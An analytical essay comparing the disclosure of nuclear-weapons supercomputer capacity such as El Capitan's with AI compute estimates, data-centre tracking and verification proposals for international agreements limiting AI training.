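American designers had more computing power than that minimum, but very little by today's standards. Before testing ended, the United States developed its warheads with codes that ran on machines with speeds from hundreds of megaflops (millions of operations per second) to a few gigaflops (billions). By 2001 a $700 desktop computer was at least as powerful as a supercomputer of the late 1980s.

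Simulating a whole weapon in three dimensions took much more computing power. Livermore and Los Alamos scientists first did it in the early 2000s on ASCI White, then the world's fastest computer, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Livermore, Los Alamos labs complete first 3-D simulation of full-system nuclear weapon*. ASCI White ran at 12.3 teraflops.

El Capitan's theoretical peak, divided by its 45,000 chips, gives 62.7 teraflops per chip, or about 63 million Mtops. (Mtops and flops count slightly different things, but the difference is tiny compared with the gaps below.)

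| Task | Speed of the computer | How many times faster one El Capitan chip is |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation design, 1995 estimate | 1,500 Mtops at most | 42,000 |
| Codes behind the last tested US warheads | up to about 3 gigaflops | 21,000 |
| Complete three-dimensional model, late-1990s US estimate | 1 million Mtops | 63 |
| First three-dimensional simulation of a whole weapon | 12.3 teraflops | 5 |

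Memory is a tighter limit than speed. The largest weapons computers of ASCI White's time had about 6.2 terabytes, and El Capitan's benchmark run implies at least 109 gigabytes per chip. A program that filled one of those older machines would therefore need up to 57 El Capitan chips, or about 0.1% of El Capitan's total. A state with a few dozen modern chips has roughly the computing power that American scientists had for their first complete simulation, though it may have none of the test data.

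The 1,500 Mtops figure is less certain than the rest of the table. Goodman and colleagues had about three months for their study and could interview the people behind only a small fraction of the programs they reviewed. They asked these people what the least powerful computer was that would do the job, and acknowledged that the question is hard for people who always want a faster machine. The US Department of Commerce paid for the study, and the government used it to justify loosening controls on computer exports in 1996. The evidence from the calculators used in 1945 doesn't depend on such estimates.

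The Wisconsin Project's *Designing the Third World Bomb* made the opposing case that fast computers are central to weapons design. It called the supercomputer "the most powerful tool known" for designing nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, and noted that American designers optimised every design by simulation before testing it. This is compatible with what Goodman and colleagues found. A designer who can discard bad ideas on a computer needs fewer tests and less time, which helps a state that already has the material and the experts. Goodman and colleagues thought that export controls could slow improvements to the weapons of existing nuclear powers, but not stop a new state from building a first bomb.

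*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a follow-up from the end of the decade, found the argument for export controls even weaker. It concluded that it was increasingly hard to find an important military use of computing that a rival would pursue and export controls would severely hinder.

### Resolution, uncertainty and certification

The number of simulations that a computer can run in a day is

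runs per day = speed on the weapons code × 86,400 seconds ÷ operations per run.

Outsiders can estimate a supercomputer's speed from benchmarks, but the number of operations a simulation needs depends on the code and the problem, which are both secret. They can still work out how much a faster machine would improve a simulation.

A weapons code divides the warhead into small cells and calculates what happens in each over many short time steps. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many, and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work grows 16-fold. *Introducing El Capitan* (2024), in Livermore's magazine *Science & Technology Review*, puts El Capitan's peak speed at more than 22 times that of its predecessor, Sierra. On the same problem, that increase would allow cells only about 2.2 times narrower.

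Livermore says El Capitan can run 3,000 standard three-dimensional problems a day, or 170 at high resolution. A high-resolution problem therefore takes almost 18 times as much work, so by the same rule its cells may be about half as wide as the standard ones. This is a guess, since the high-resolution runs might also include more physics. Even if it is right, it gives only the ratio of the cell sizes, and a foreign designer would want the sizes themselves.

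Capacity matters more for how many simulations a laboratory can run. Designers don't know the exact properties of an ageing part, so they run the same simulation many times with small changes and see how much the result varies. Johnston reported that the weapons programme expected to use Sequoia for such uncertainty studies of the B61 and W78 warheads. Los Alamos had earlier run 23,000 structural simulations of an earth-penetrating B61 bomb and checked the results against a small number of drop tests.

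If ten properties of a warhead are uncertain and each could be low, medium or high, there are 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. At Livermore's published rates, El Capitan would simulate them all in 20 days at standard resolution and in almost a year at high resolution. Real studies test a well-chosen sample instead, but they still face what the National Academies describe as a trade-off between sophisticated modelling and the need to explore a large range of designs efficiently. According to Science & Technology Review, El Capitan allows researchers to move from large sets of one- and two-dimensional simulations to larger sets in two and three dimensions.

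A large published capacity suggests that a state wants to certify its warheads by simulation instead of explosive tests. But a small capacity doesn't show that a state distrusts its warheads. Goodman and colleagues thought that American methods of maintaining confidence in old weapons would require the most powerful computers available, while other countries could use simpler measures that need far less computing. A state could, for example, rebuild its warheads to the same design at regular intervals.

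### Which facts about weapons computing are secret

Under American law, Restricted Data covers "all data" concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, according to the *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List*, a guide to recognising classified documents. Read literally, this might include the speed of a computer that simulates warheads.

The government has long classified only some information about weapons calculations. In 1946 it declassified methods of applied mathematics, including ways of calculating shock waves, so long as scientists illustrated them with unclassified subjects. In 1948 it extended this to mathematics and computational methods in general, provided they didn't reveal information that was secret for other reasons. The most relevant decision came in 1983, when it declassified the "Fact that multidimensional radiation - hydrodynamic codes are used for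 weapons design". These codes calculate how material and radiation move together in an explosion. Before then, it was officially secret that American designers used them.

The 1983 decision covers only the fact of their use. That year the government also released calculated data on how materials behave under pressure, but for the heaviest elements, including uranium and plutonium, it withheld data at the pressures useful to weapon designers. It also kept secret the average amounts of plutonium and uranium in American warheads. A rival with a fast computer would want this withheld information most, because it supplies the inputs to a simulation.

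The section on design processes and tools in the Department of Energy's list has no entry on computer speed. The list covers only facts that were once secret, so the most likely explanation is that the government never treated speed as Restricted Data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* says that the 2002 edition was the last, and that the department marked it "Official Use Only" and released it only after the federation filed a freedom of information request.

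### Why the laboratories announce their speed

The law lets the laboratories publish their computers' speeds, and one reason to do so is deterrence. Nuclear tests, recorded by seismometers around the world, showed other governments that the weapons worked. Without tests, stewardship needed other evidence. Physics Today reports that the laboratories' scientific work was meant to demonstrate their continued nuclear competence and so add to deterrence. When NNSA announced El Capitan's first place in 2024, it linked the machine to "maintaining a credible nuclear deterrent while upholding international arms control agreements". That message is for allies who rely on American protection as well as for rivals.

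A high ranking is weak evidence that any particular warhead works, since the HPL benchmark involves no weapons physics. It shows that the government is still spending heavily on the problem, which could reasonably give an ally some reassurance. Rivals can also check the ranking, at least roughly, without the United States revealing anything about a warhead.

A more ordinary reason is that the weapons laboratories have to persuade Congress to replace these computers every few years, and officials have not always taken the need for granted. JASON (2003), a group of scientists that advises the government, studied for NNSA how much delaying new purchases would increase the risk to the stockpile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that without significantly more money the simulation programme would reach its weapons milestones late or perhaps never. It also noted the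 programme's place at the top of the world supercomputer ranking. The National Academies expect NNSA's demand for computing to keep growing beyond exascale. First place in a ranking is easier to explain to a member of Congress than a better model of plutonium, but how much it has influenced any vote is unknown.

Publicity also helps with staff and suppliers. In *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship*, an earlier JASON review, Drell, Callan and colleagues (1994) said one purpose of the programme's science was to attract good scientists and engineers. Someone deciding between a weapons laboratory and a university can't read the laboratory's classified papers, but can see which computer they would use. El Capitan's first place is also an advertisement for HPE, which built it, and AMD, which made its chips, and NNSA named both companies in its announcement. If a Chinese centre named its suppliers,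 they might face sanctions, but American suppliers don't face that risk.

### Simulation and the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United States signed in 1996 but has not ratified, prohibits nuclear explosions but not computer simulations of them. Its preamble, however, presents the end of testing as a way to constrain improvements to nuclear weapons and stop the development of advanced new types. Some arms control advocates argue that weapons supercomputers undermine this purpose because they let designers continue work the ban was meant to end.

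The critics include Tri-Valley CAREs, a Livermore group that campaigns on nuclear weapons and waste. One of its reports describes a simpler part of maintaining the stockpile, in which the Department of Energy took apart eleven warheads of each design every year to examine and test the components. Critics ask why the laboratory needs the world's fastest computer if inspectors can find ageing parts this way and factories can replace them with the same design. Some also worried that the science behind the simulations would spread to other countries through espionage or classification mistakes.

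The laboratories reply that simulation allows them to avoid testing. According to Johnston, Livermore said that Sequoia's capabilities would help ensure that the country never had to return to nuclear testing. An NNSA official added that they provided confidence in the deterrent as treaties reduced its size. A fault in any one type of warhead does become more serious when there are fewer warheads of fewer types. The laboratories also argue that the materials in their old weapons may not age as expected, and that they can't learn from inspecting a part how a change in it would affect the explosion.

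For years they could also say that nobody was designing new weapons. *The Artisanal Nuke* states that the United States does not design, build or test new weapons. That answer is much weaker now that the laboratories are working on the W87-1 and the W93. Rob Neely, who runs Livermore's weapons simulation programme, told Science & Technology Review that the country might need to field a weapon quickly to fill a gap in its deterrent, and that simulation would then be key to "rapidly converging to a viable design".

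The critics are right that supercomputers help with design, but designing without further testing was possible before them. In 1963 the government declassified a statement that the United States could, "without further testing", develop a warhead of 50 to 60 megatons for the B-52 bomber. American designers at the time had far less computing power than a modern phone, but they had years of test results. Simulation probably lets designers safely move further from a tested design. A radically new design would still be a gamble, because they would have no comparable explosion to check the code against.

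Outsiders are more likely to learn about a new warhead from the budget than from a computer's speed, because Congress has to fund the warhead's development and production, and budget documents list the weapons by name.

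## What computing power reveals about an AI programme

El Capitan's speed reveals little about any particular warhead, because a weapon also depends on plutonium, test data and experienced designers. AI developers also need data and skilled staff, but computing is usually their scarcest input, and they can test a model as soon as they finish training it. A published figure for an AI cluster's computing capacity therefore gives outsiders a much better idea of what the programme can produce.

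### Training computation and ability

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that this number has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, call the growth in training computation a major driver of AI's improving abilities. The speed of the fastest AI machines grew only about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, so training runs must also have become longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs.

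A model's ability is closely linked to the number of operations used to train it, so Epoch AI can estimate that number from the model's scores on standard tests. It does this for the many models whose developers don't publish the size of their training runs, using a curve fitted to models for which the number is known. When its researchers tested the method by hiding known figures and estimating them from the scores, they were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. They estimated 2.6 × 10^25 operations for the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models, and the true number was 3.8 × 10^25. Their estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was 4.6 times too high, which means its developers had reached scores that would normally take a much larger run.

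The curve works only for models of similar efficiency, because training methods keep improving. Epoch AI doesn't use it for reasoning models, which do much of their computing while answering a question.

### El Capitan as an AI machine

AMD designed El Capitan's MI300A chips for AI as well as simulation. It states a peak of 980.6 teraflops per chip in 16-bit arithmetic and 61.3 in 64-bit arithmetic. Livermore now lists 46,080 chips in the machine, which gives a total 16-bit peak of about 45.2 exaflops.

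AMD's figure is more likely to be right than the 18.2 exaflops that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives at that precision. The laboratory's page lists 122.6 teraflops per chip at 32 bits, which would make 5.6 exaflops for the machine, but it gives the total as 3.8. El Capitan also scored 16.7 exaflops on HPL-MxP. That would be 92% of an 18.2-exaflop peak, which is hard to believe of a machine that reaches 64% of its peak on ordinary HPL.

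Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts one H100 as 1.979 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic. The MI300A reaches 1.96 petaflops, or 0.99 of an H100, so El Capitan comes to about 45,600 H100-equivalents.

The time that a training run takes is

days = operations ÷ (chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × 86,400).

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for the main phase of training, and the table uses 35%. In July 2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Newer models have probably used more computing, so the last row scales the Grok 4 estimate up to mid-2026 using Epoch AI's figure of fivefold annual growth.

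| Training run | Operations | El Capitan | 200,000 H100s | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 15 days | 4 days | 11 hours |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 1 year | 84 days | 11 days |
| Projected, mid-2026 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 5 years | 14 months | 57 days |

The 200,000 H100s roughly match Colossus, the cluster xAI had running in Memphis, Tennessee, in March 2025. Epoch AI put its successor, Colossus 2, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents at the end of November 2026.

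These times are optimistic for El Capitan. At 15% utilisation, the Grok 4 run would take 2.3 years. Under Livermore's normal job limits, the run would have to be split into about a thousand jobs of the largest size, one after another. It would also leave no capacity for warhead simulations.

The same formula gives the largest run a machine could complete in a fixed period. In six months at 35% utilisation, El Capitan could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for any model on its mid-2025 list except Grok 3, but only a tenth of the mid-2026 projection. Even at the chips' full theoretical speed, which no program achieves, the total would be 7 × 10^26.

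Anyone who knows El Capitan's chip type and chip count can estimate, to within a factor of about three, the largest AI model it could train by a given date. Disclosing an AI cluster's capacity therefore comes close to disclosing the maximum size of the next model trained on it.

### Why two programmes with equal capacity can differ

Computing capacity limits how many operations a developer can run, but developers differ in how much ability they get from each one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people in the field suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods. Ranking the developers by training computation alone would have overstated xAI's lead.

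Finding better methods also takes computing. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went into the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. These are shares of money, and three companies are a small sample, but final training runs took less than a quarter of the spending at all three, although the companies differ greatly in size.

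Developers therefore normally train models far smaller than their capacity would allow. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and development and inference (running finished models for users). If the 2024 share still held, about a twentieth of its computing went into final training runs. A government in a hurry could concentrate far more of its capacity on one model, but it would have less left for the experiments that make a large run worthwhile.

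A developer with little computing power can skip some of that work through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of one built with much more. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude to train MiniMax's own. An intelligence analyst who knew only MiniMax's computing capacity would have underestimated its models.

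A defence ministry that had finished training a model might care most about how many copies it could run at once. Running them, known as inference, would use the same chips as training, and a chip can't do both at the same time. Outsiders can therefore use a declared total to set an upper limit on either use, even if they don't know how the ministry splits its chips between them.

### Which speed to declare

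HPL would be the wrong measure for an AI agreement. LineShine ranks first in the TOP500 on HPL but fourth on HPL-MxP. According to TOP500, the ratio of a machine's HPL-MxP score to its HPL score is 3.6 for LineShine, 9.2 for El Capitan, 11.5 for the American machine Aurora and 24.4 for CHIE-4, which belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank. If HPL-MxP were a fair guide to AI work, LineShine would be equivalent to about 21,600 H100s, or 1.5% of Colossus 2.

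The missing AI clusters would do well even on HPL. Microsoft's Eagle, with the 14,400 H100s listed in State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*, scored 561.2 petaflops, or 39 teraflops per chip. At that rate the original Colossus would have scored 7.8 exaflops, about 3.5 times as much as LineShine. Its larger size would lower that score somewhat, but hardly enough to put it behind LineShine.

The H100-equivalent is a better unit because inspectors can calculate it from the type and number of chips, without running a benchmark. It has weaknesses of its own:

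- **Precision changes over time.** Pilz and colleagues found that training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, and partly to 8-bit, between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI bases its unit on 8-bit speed because it believes most of the largest runs now use that precision. Inference often uses 4-bit numbers.
- **Manufacturers publish more than one peak.** AMD lists the MI300A at 1.96 petaflops for 8-bit arithmetic and at 3.92 with "structured sparsity", a technique that skips some of the multiplications. An owner who used the second figure would double its declared capacity.
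- **Peak speed ignores memory and networking.** The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections, so Denain and Wu assume that it achieves lower utilisation. For inference the problem is serious enough that Epoch AI introduced a separate index in November 2026, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes as a comparison that includes memory and communication between chips.

A registry could avoid most of these problems by asking for the chip model, the number of chips and the network that links them, and letting readers calculate the computing power. The 16-bit total on Livermore's hardware page, for example, understates El Capitan's AI capacity by a factor of 2.5, apparently by mistake.

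### Growth, tenants and work that moves

El Capitan grew by about 3% in a year, while Colossus 2 grows by several times El Capitan's capacity at a time. A June 2026 prospectus from SpaceX, which now owns xAI and calls it SpaceXAI, reported that 220,000 chips had been brought online at the site. On 25 September Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the site had 550,000 chips and promised 220,000 more the following week and another 220,000 in November (State of AI Report). On 27 November Epoch AI still estimated the site's capacity at 1.112 million H100-equivalents. By 30 November its estimate was 1.475 million, an increase of eight times El Capitan's capacity. The chips probably arrived over a longer period and the analysts recorded them together.

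The record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, a figure for the largest site would be too low by a factor of 1.8 after six months, the interval between TOP500 editions, and by a factor of 3.3 after a year. Power supply is a somewhat steadier indicator, since its record doubles every ten months.

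It is harder to tell whose capacity a site represents when it has several tenants. The weapons laboratories share El Capitan, but they all work for the NNSA. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI rents out chips to Google, Anthropic and the start-up Reflection. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Epoch AI says that how a site is divided between tenants is often secret, so its estimates for individual developers have wide ranges. For the end of 2025 it put OpenAI at 1.7 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.25 to 2.2 million) and Google DeepMind at 1.6 million (1.0 to 2.5 million). DeepMind's range is wider partly because outsiders don't know how much of Google's enormous stock of chips it uses.

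A defence ministry could also rent computing from a cloud company, in which case a list of its own clusters would understate its programme. Epoch AI estimates that the top developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using about 10% to 15%. A government that controlled its cloud companies would have a large reserve of computing to draw on.

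Developers can also move work between sites, since experiments and inference can already run wherever there are free chips. A single large training run is harder to divide because its chips have to exchange results constantly, but Pilz and colleagues expect companies to spread runs over several sites as they run short of electricity at any one site. If the observed trends continued, the leading machine in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial facility draws. If runs were spread over several sites, the capacity of one site would no longer limit the size of a model, and outsiders would need to know the total capacity of all the sites a developer could link.

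### What outsiders already know

Much of this capacity is public even though no government has declared it. Epoch AI keeps a database of large AI data centres, and its staff find most of them through news reports, company announcements and other databases. They find others by searching satellite images. After The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, they looked for cleared land in Madison County, found large buildings on it, and matched them to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

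Three features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in such images: rows of cooling units with fans, backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The researchers estimate how much heat each cooling unit can remove from its type, its size and the number of fans. From this they work out the power available to the computers:

computing power supply = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

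Estimating computing power from cooling capacity requires an allowance for heat from lights and power equipment. A count of seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, led to an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Local permits are another source, since companies usually need one for their diesel generators and have to state how many there are.

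In the last step, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing the power by the consumption of one chip, plus an allowance for the rest of the server and the network. By default, it includes this allowance by multiplying the chip's rated power by 1.74. Where it doesn't know which chips a building holds, it guesses from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. Applied to El Capitan's published peak of 36 megawatts and the MI300A's rating of 550 watts, the method gives about 37,600 chips, which is 18% too few. Each MI300A already contains an ordinary processor, so the machine needs less additional hardware than the formula assumes. This is a respectable result for a calculation that uses no information from inside the building except the chip model.

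Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, but it has made larger errors. It first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building's size, because the analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch's cooling model doesn't work on them.

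By 30 November 2026 the database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts for computers. The table lists the five sites with the most AI capacity, based on Epoch AI data, and includes El Capitan for comparison.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computers (megawatts) | Multiple of El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 32 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 | 22 |
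| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 | 18 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 17 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | 17 |
| El Capitan | NNSA | 45,600 | 36 | 1 |

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June, gives a figure of 26% for the end of March. The 90% range for the December figure is 30% to 79%, so "about half" is a fair but uncertain summary. The covered portion is also unrepresentative, because it consists mostly of American sites and leaves out nearly everything that opened before 2024.

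Public sources also disagree about particular sites. For Stargate Abilene, in Texas, State of AI Report counts at least 131,000 chips, the number Oracle said it had delivered there in a single quarter. Epoch AI's figure of a million H100-equivalents would require several times as many chips, even if all were the newest models. An official declaration would settle such differences, with little burden on Oracle.

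### What a declaration would still give away

A declaration of a large commercial data centre in the United States would reveal little that rivals can't already estimate. They know where it is, who owns it and roughly how much power it uses. The declaration would add the exact mix of chips and perhaps the tenants. Companies sometimes reveal such facts themselves. OpenAI has published the power capacity of its computing for three years running, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025.

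Location is more sensitive for AI clusters than for weapons simulation computers. Livermore's address is public, but an attack that stopped El Capitan would delay studies of the warheads and leave the warheads intact. A cluster that officers relied on every day in a war would be a much more attractive target. The equipment that identifies a data centre from above, such as its substation and cooling units, is also the easiest to damage because it stands outside the building.

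There seems to be little public evidence on whether lists of sites have helped attackers. A state with long-range missiles has satellites or can buy satellite images, and would find a gigawatt site without a published address. The address would be more useful to saboteurs who lack such images. Governments could reduce that risk by exchanging addresses confidentially, but then outside researchers couldn't check the declarations.

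An earlier Epoch AI dataset gave the capacity of clusters in China without their locations. To protect its sources, Epoch AI removed the names and links and rounded the figures to one significant digit, so readers could add up Chinese capacity but could not check any one entry. It has since identified at least one site, a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, whose AI capacity it estimated in November 2026 at 7% of Colossus 2's. Based on Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 before the late-November increase, that would be about 78,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.7 times El Capitan. Huawei would have had more to lose than Oracle by declaring the site's capacity, because the site runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips and the chip count would show how many it can make.

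Military clusters, especially small ones, remain the most secret. A ministry can build one on a closed base without a press release or a searchable local permit. Epoch AI says it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 could hold about 118,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in under five months.

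## What AI agreements would need to know beyond capacity

Even with a complete list of AI clusters, including military ones, governments would know only how large a model each state could train. If an agreement limited training, they would also need to know what the clusters were doing. The United States keeps that part of El Capitan's record secret.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose staff think that AI far smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Under its 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, states would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, or above 10^23 for further training of an existing model. Runs above 10^22 would need approval.

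These limits are low. MIRI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 3 × 10^24 operations, and counts between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. It set the limits below the level it considers dangerous because each year developers find ways to reach the same ability with about a third of the computing.

The draft covers any linked group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so the draft does not cover smaller groups. The definition's last example of a covered cluster is "every supercomputer".

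Each state would have 120 days to move its clusters to declared sites and give an international technical body a register of them. The register would list each cluster's location, the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and how the chips are linked. States would update it every 90 days and would need permission to move any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. That rule could settle discrepancies like the one between Livermore's chip counts for El Capitan.

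The provisions described so far would create a legal obligation to disclose roughly what a TOP500 entry contains, plus serial numbers. The article on chip use goes much further. It provides for continuous monitoring at every declared site by resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and sensors for power, heat and network traffic. Operators might also have to declare their workloads, and the technical body could rerun some of them to check the declarations. If the body couldn't rule out forbidden activity, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

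For a training run that needed approval, the operator would have to submit all the code and give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the data. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site, before it started.

### How inspectors would account for a cluster's time

Other proposals rely on similar methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a record of what its chips have done and inspectors test whether the record is correct. (Aaron Scher later co-wrote the MIRI draft.) The owner then has to show that too little time remains unexplained for a forbidden run:

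unexplained operations = capacity × time − operations in verified workloads.

A declaration of capacity doesn't show what the computers are used for. To verify a workload, inspectors would rerun part of it in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They doubt that inspectors could classify workloads from power consumption alone if a government were trying to cheat, but think it might work if the inspectors could temporarily see the code.

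*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the problem into checking the workloads that states declare and ruling out undeclared ones. It describes six largely separate ways to do this:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
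- ordinary intelligence work

The technical methods need years of development before they could withstand a determined government's attempts to defeat them. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but their effectiveness is unclear.

Counting the chips in a data centre is much easier than finding out what they are used for, and a visit alone wouldn't reveal much about the workload. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think inspectors could detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity.

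Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that expert opinion on building checks into the hardware ranges from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

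### What the proposals say about military sites

Harack and colleagues address secrecy most directly. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. They propose special-purpose monitoring devices in each side's data centres and a shared data centre that both sides can inspect, which could check sensitive data without revealing it. They also advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible.

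MIRI's draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sites that matter to national security. In its commentary, MIRI acknowledges that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, even of computers that have nothing to do with AI. MIRI still thinks inspectors must confirm that these machines aren't doing dangerous AI work, but it leaves the method to negotiation. It also worries that different rules for different sites could look unfair.

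The UN board includes military use among the things states might want to verify. It warns that even a cluster's location or capacity could reveal other strategic secrets. The United States publishes both for El Capitan, so it evidently isn't worried about this in that case.

According to the RAND paper, an agreement could treat refusing an inspection as presumed evidence of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Under such a rule, a government that kept inspectors out of a weapons laboratory to protect warhead designs would look the same as one hiding a forbidden AI model.

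### AI work on the weapons laboratories' computers

An inspector would have reason to ask what these computers are doing, because the laboratories already use them for AI. When El Capitan first topped the TOP500, LLNL said the machine would support "intelligent AI assistants trained on classified data". LLNL now hosts open-weight language models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) on its classified network as well as its open ones. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund 2026), a set of slides for an outside review in April, also lists the hardware and software available to staff who want to train or fine-tune models on the laboratory's own data.

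The three weapons laboratories have also trained a model together without pooling their data. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes the prototype, named Chandler. Each laboratory trained a copy on its own computers and shared only the parameters, which software averaged and sent back for the next round. Researchers found that the training software also ran well at scale on El Capitan. The article doesn't give the model's size or say whether the prototype used classified data, but an NNSA official, Si Hammond, said the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified datasets.

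In August 2025, Venado, the classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, was running OpenAI's o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory 2025). Researchers at all three weapons laboratories share the computer, and its planned uses include studying how plutonium ages. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, or roughly 2,560 H100-equivalents, which is 160 times MIRI's threshold. MIRI's draft agreement allows states to keep running existing models, so this use would be legal, provided inspectors could confirm that Venado wasn't also training a new one.

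Los Alamos's next classified computer, Mission, will combine simulation with AI and, according to the laboratory, will run only classified work. It and a companion machine, Vision, should be fully in service in 2027 and 2028, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners*. In a request to industry with responses due in January 2026, NNSA asked for ideas on developing AI in classified settings and mentioned "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". That may mean only models that get better at physics with use, but an inspector enforcing MIRI's draft would ask what it meant. HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts, summarises the request as covering links to existing classified supercomputers and faster development of nuclear weapons.

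Some of the work has already produced a test vehicle, Aires Tide, which engineers dropped from 32,000 feet over Utah in May 2026. NNSA says they designed it with the help of AI and used both Venado and El Capitan. Not all classified weapons computing takes place on machines that the laboratories list. NNSA now has a cloud service, set up with Amazon Web Services, that can process Secret/Restricted Data and supports simulation and advanced computing.

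### El Capitan under the draft

El Capitan's 45,600 H100-equivalents are about 2,850 times the threshold in MIRI's draft. Livermore couldn't exempt the machine by arguing that it is for physics, because the draft counts capacity regardless of what the chips were built for. LineShine would also count, although it has no AI accelerators.

The table shows how long three machines, running at 35% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, would take to reach various limits on training compute. The 10^26 and 10^27 rows are hypothetical limits closer to the size of today's largest runs.

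| Limit on a run (operations) | Venado | El Capitan | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (MIRI: needs approval) | 3 hours | 11 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 10^23 (MIRI: ban on further training of existing models) | 31 hours | 1.8 hours | 3 minutes |
| 10^24 (MIRI: ban on all training runs) | 13 days | 18 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10^26 | 3.6 years | 73 days | 2.3 days |
| 10^27 | 36 years | 2 years | 23 days |

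El Capitan could finish a run of 10^24 operations in 18 hours, which is 0.2% of a year. For compute accounting to rule out such a run, inspectors would have to verify what the machine did for at least 99.8% of the year. Most of that time presumably goes to warhead simulations. Inspectors could not rerun those simulations in a shared data centre, because the laboratory is protecting the codes and their inputs.

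The rules on training data would cause similar trouble. A common estimate for the computation needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters would reach 10^22 operations after about 24 billion tokens. An assistant fine-tuned on a billion tokens of classified reports would stay far below that and need no approval. But if Livermore trained one on a much larger body of simulation results, it would have to show the data to the technical body's staff, some of whom might come from countries without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to help any such country make them.

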